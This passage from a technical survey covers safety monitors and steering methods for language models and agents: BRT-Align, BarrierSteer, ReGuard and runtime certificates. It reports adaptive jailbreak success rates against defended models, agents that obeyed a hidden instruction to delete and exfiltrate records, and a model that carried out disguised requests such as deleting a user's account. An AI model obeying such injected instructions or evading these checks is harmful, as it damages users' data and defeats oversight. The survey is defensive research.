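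V(z) = min over the rest of the response of ℓ

This formula has no maximum over actions, so it describes what the model does without help. If V were exact and the hidden state determined the rest of the response, the region where V is positive would be an inner approximation of the maximal safe set. Labels are also easier to get here than for most robots, because a finished response with nothing offensive in it proves that every state along the way was safe, whereas a robot's trial may have ended before a failure appeared.

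Karnik and Bansal trained two versions. One labels every state according to the finished response, and the other uses the recursive value equation. They compared both with SaP, which fits a flat-sided region around safe hidden states, and RE-Control, which learns a value for the finished response. The table shows the results for Llama2-7b.

| Monitor | Offensive responses missed | False alarms on inoffensive responses |
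|---|---|---|
| SaP | 0% | 99.5% |
| RE-Control | 100% | 0% |
| BRT-Align, final labels | 4% | 16% |
| BRT-Align, recursive | 1.5% | 25% |

About 10% of this model's responses across the three test sets were offensive. At that rate, roughly 70% of the recursive version's alarms would be false. The recursive version raised its first correct alarm between the 7th and 12th token on average, depending on the model.

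BRT-Align can also steer a model's responses by sampling random changes to the hidden state when V falls to a threshold and applying the one with the highest V. On prompts that had led to offensive responses, the recursive version made 54% to 85% of responses inoffensive across five models, compared with 17% to 48% for RE-Control and 12% to 40% for SaP. The steered text was usually less closely related to the prompt.

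The results on all prompts are less impressive. Without steering, 8% of Qwen2-1.5B's responses were offensive. If steering fixed 85% of these, about 1.2% of all responses should still be offensive, but 3.2% were. This suggests that steering made some inoffensive responses offensive, although the test on all prompts used only one training run. The cause may be the size of the changes to the hidden state, which could reach 100 for this model, while its largest hidden state measured 80. Such changes can produce states unlike any in the training data, and choosing the highest of many estimated values favours overestimates.

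The learned set includes some states that lead to offensive text, so it is not an inner approximation. It may also include many that lead to other kinds of harm, since polite instructions for making a poison would pass a classifier of offensive language. The classifier passed at least 95.9% of each model's unsteered responses to UltraSafety, a set of prompts written as harmful instructions. This high rate may be due more to the classifier's narrow focus on offensive language than to the safety of the responses.

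### Correcting hidden states with barrier functions

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, used a classifier of harmful content. Their method, BarrierSteer, learns several barrier functions of the hidden state and treats a state as safe if all of them are nonnegative. The training data consisted of about 2.75 million hidden states per model, taken from responses to 320 harmful requests. Every token in a harmful response was labeled unsafe, including any harmless opening words.

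BarrierSteer combines the barriers into one function B that never exceeds the lowest of them. If B is negative, the method makes the smallest change to the hidden state's motion that satisfies the barrier condition described earlier, with a constant α:

rate of change of B ≥ −αB

The method assumes that the hidden state moves exactly as commanded, with no limit on the command. Under that assumption, almost any set with a smooth edge is invariant. A car that could change its position and speed without limit would satisfy the barrier condition for v² ≤ 12d as easily as for v² ≤ 10d. Meeting the condition therefore keeps the state inside the learned set, but it is not evidence that the set contains only harmless states.

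When the state is outside the safe set, the condition guarantees only gradual progress toward it. At the default strength, α = 0.01, a violation shrinks by about 1% per token, so halving it could take 69 tokens. Tran and colleagues state that one correction may not bring the state into the set, and that later layers can still produce harmful text from a state classified as safe.

The method was tested on 80 new harmful requests with nine kinds of attack that also appeared in training. It was then tested against an adaptive attack, which searches for prompts that defeat the defended model. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

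| Model | Nine attacks: no defence | SaP | BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack: no defence | SaP | BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 8.0% | 0% | 70% | 67% | 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 23.9% | 0.8% | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 6.9% | 1.3% | 72% | 76% | 2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 5.4% | 0.7% | 62% | 63% | 25% |

Refusals of harmless prompts rose by at most 4 percentage points. Scores on school mathematics problems stayed within 2 points for three of the models, but Qwen2-1.5B's fell from 25% to 13%. Three other steering methods, including SaP, caused a similar drop, and reducing α tenfold did not restore the score. The drop may therefore come from how these methods edit hidden states rather than from the barriers.

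An attack can succeed because the learned set includes a harmful state or because the correction is too weak. For Qwen2-1.5B, raising α to 1 cut the adaptive attack's success rate to 3%. BarrierSteer acts only on states outside the learned set, so the drop suggests that the corrections had been too weak. But the same change raised the refusal rate for harmless prompts to 77%, which means that the set is too small in some places and leaves out states that harmless conversations often pass through. Nobody has shown that it excludes every harmful state.

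The direction of the correction matters too. For Gemma-2-9B, Tran and colleagues also used the same barriers only to decide when to apply a fixed change to the hidden state. The nine attacks succeeded 12.5% of the time with one such change and 18.2% with another, compared with 0% for BarrierSteer.

### When refusing is the unsafe action

Most safeguards for language models respond to danger by refusing. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Refusal to Recovery* that refusal can itself cause harm. If an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle at high speed and a safeguard blocks its output, the car crashes because nothing steers it away.

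Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, explain why refusal carried over from chatbots to agents. When a chatbot's text is itself harmful, withholding it prevents the harm. An agent's action is often harmful because it exceeds what the user authorised, which may not be apparent from the text. Refusing can then leave the user stranded, and training a model to refuse can make it react to suspicious wording instead of danger. They cite a model that was trained to reject attacks but carried out 78% of a set of disguised requests, including one to delete a user's account as part of a supposed test, which the original model had refused.

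Refusal is a backup policy, and like any backup policy it is safe only from some states. A chatbot has nothing left to do after it refuses, but a water supply still has to be run after the agent in charge of it stops. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes a scenario in which halting an agent leaves desalination plants down for days, and the people who depend on them have no other water.

### A guardrail that learns to recover

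Pandya and colleagues built ReGuard, a guardrail that replaces a dangerous action instead of just blocking it. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter language model to estimate the safety value of each possible action from a text description of the situation. The margin comes from the simulated outcome, such as the distance to an obstacle or the money left in a budget. Reinforcement learning then produces the value function and the recovery policy together, much as in the camera-based robot filters.

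In the driving test, the car travelled at a constant speed between two round obstacles, and every half second the model chose to steer left, right or straight ahead. The team chose driving because they could compute a good reference policy from the car's true position and heading. Each policy in the table below drove throughout. "Wrongly accepted" is the share of unrecoverable actions that the monitor classified as safe, where an action counts as unrecoverable if the policy's own attempt to recover from it failed. "Wrongly rejected" is the share of recoverable actions that the monitor classified as unsafe, where an action counts as recoverable if the best policy could have recovered from it.

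| Policy | Reached the goal | Failed | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, with true state | 85% | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| ReGuard | 77% | 19% | 44% | 1% |
| Trained on another model's judgments | 44% | 56% | not measured | not measured |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 40% | 59% | 8% | 94% |

ReGuard's set is clearly not an inner approximation of the states from which its own policy can recover. Yet its classification of states as safe matched the reference with an F1 score of 0.99. Both results can hold because the reference is based on what the best policy could do, and ReGuard's policy is worse. A filter that relies on ReGuard's policy needs the smaller set of states from which that policy can recover.

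The training equation also averages the value over possible next states. If an action leads to a margin of 5 metres nine times out of ten and −10 metres otherwise, the average is 3.5 metres, so the action looks safe despite a 10% chance of failure. The averaging did not affect the test because the driving simulator was deterministic, but it could matter for an agent dealing with people or websites.

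The team also used ReGuard as a filter for three other language models and compared it with a monitor that stopped the simulation when it predicted a collision at the next step. The monitor had the lowest failure rate, but only because stopping the simulation prevented the crash, whereas a real car would have kept moving. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models. Giving the monitor a recovery policy helped little, because by the time it raised an alarm the car often had no room left to turn.

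In the shopping test, the agent could remove at most five items from a cart and had to get the total below $50 before checkout. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight starting carts. The model ReGuard was trained from succeeded with five, but a difference of two carts is only weak evidence that the training helped.

In a third test, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a driver simulated by a language model. The failure rate fell from 55% to 25%, but ReGuard intervened on 62% of steps, and the researchers supplied the correct steering action for it to put into words. With a driver who listened only to urgent advice, the failure rate fell from 68% to 57%.

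### Why these sets are harder to check than a robot's

For a simple car, engineers can compute the true safe set on a grid and count a learned set's errors against it. No such reference exists for harmful text. Karnik and Bansal used one classifier both to train and to test their method, and Tran and colleagues did the same. If the classifier misses a kind of harm, the method learns to allow it and the harmful text passes the test. Researchers also can't measure how much of the true safe set a method recovers, because they don't know the size of that set.

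Engineers also have no trusted model of how the hidden state changes. They can run the language model, which is more accurate than most robot simulators, but its next step depends on the whole text. Two texts might give the same hidden state at one layer and still continue differently, so a function of that state alone can't be right for both. If the model picks its tokens at random, even one text has many continuations. An agent's next state also depends on websites, other software and people. ReGuard learns in a simulator, so it doesn't need a written model, but Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks have no reliable simulator.

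The third difference is that attackers choose the inputs. A robot's surroundings may change, but rarely because someone is trying to make its filter fail. Random tests bound the failure rate only for inputs like those sampled, and an adaptive attacker looks for others. With BarrierSteer on Gemma-2-9B, the familiar attacks succeeded 0% of the time and the adaptive one 53%.

### The fallback needs checking too

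Even if Pandya and colleagues are right to argue against refusal, a learned recovery policy may still be unsafe. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, require a backup policy to bring the system safely into a known safe set and keep it there, as in the robot filters described earlier. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) reserves the term "backup policy" for policies with this guarantee and calls any other candidate a "fallback policy". ReGuard's policy is a fallback policy, because Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, though they suggest testing the trained guardrail with conformal prediction.

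Undoing an agent's actions can also cause harm. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, an agent restored to an earlier point may write its requests slightly differently the second time, so a payment service could treat a repeated payment as a new one. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey provided any way to roll back.

Some designs check each action against explicit rules. *LEANGUARD* (2026) lets a tool call through only if it satisfies a formal policy. It can also repair a rejected call and prove that the new one complies. The proof only establishes compliance with the written policy, so a compliant call can still cause harm the policy doesn't cover.

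Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates*, come closer to an inner approximation. They replace the agent's history with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it has permission to write files. From logs, they estimate how often each tool call leads from one combination of facts to another, then assume the worst probabilities consistent with the data. Suppose a call has two possible outcomes, one of them harmful, and caused no harm in 1,000 logged uses. Considered alone, it is still assigned a 4% chance of harm at 95% confidence. A call with too little data is assigned a 100% chance. Their filter then forbids calls until even the worst possible agent has an acceptably low risk over the whole task.

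On a small grid with known probabilities, the bound held in all 200 sets of simulated logs. But it was very conservative, averaging 7.4% with 12,000 logged runs when the true worst-case risk was 0.8%.

They also tested the filter on agents that edited files, and some of these agents read a hidden instruction to delete records and send them out. One agent caused harm in 85% of runs without the filter, while seven agents caused none in 1,050 runs with it. The largest language model completed its task in 55% of runs with or without the filter. A smaller one improved from 3% to 39% because the filter blocked its premature call and let it try again instead of ending the run.

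The guarantee holds only if the chosen facts capture everything in the history that affects the next step. Baheri and Wei's statistical test can reveal a missing fact but can't prove that none is missing. Baheri and Wei also assume that the agent can always halt safely and hand over to a person. That assumption is reasonable for editing files, but it excludes the cases that motivated Pandya and colleagues, such as a moving car.
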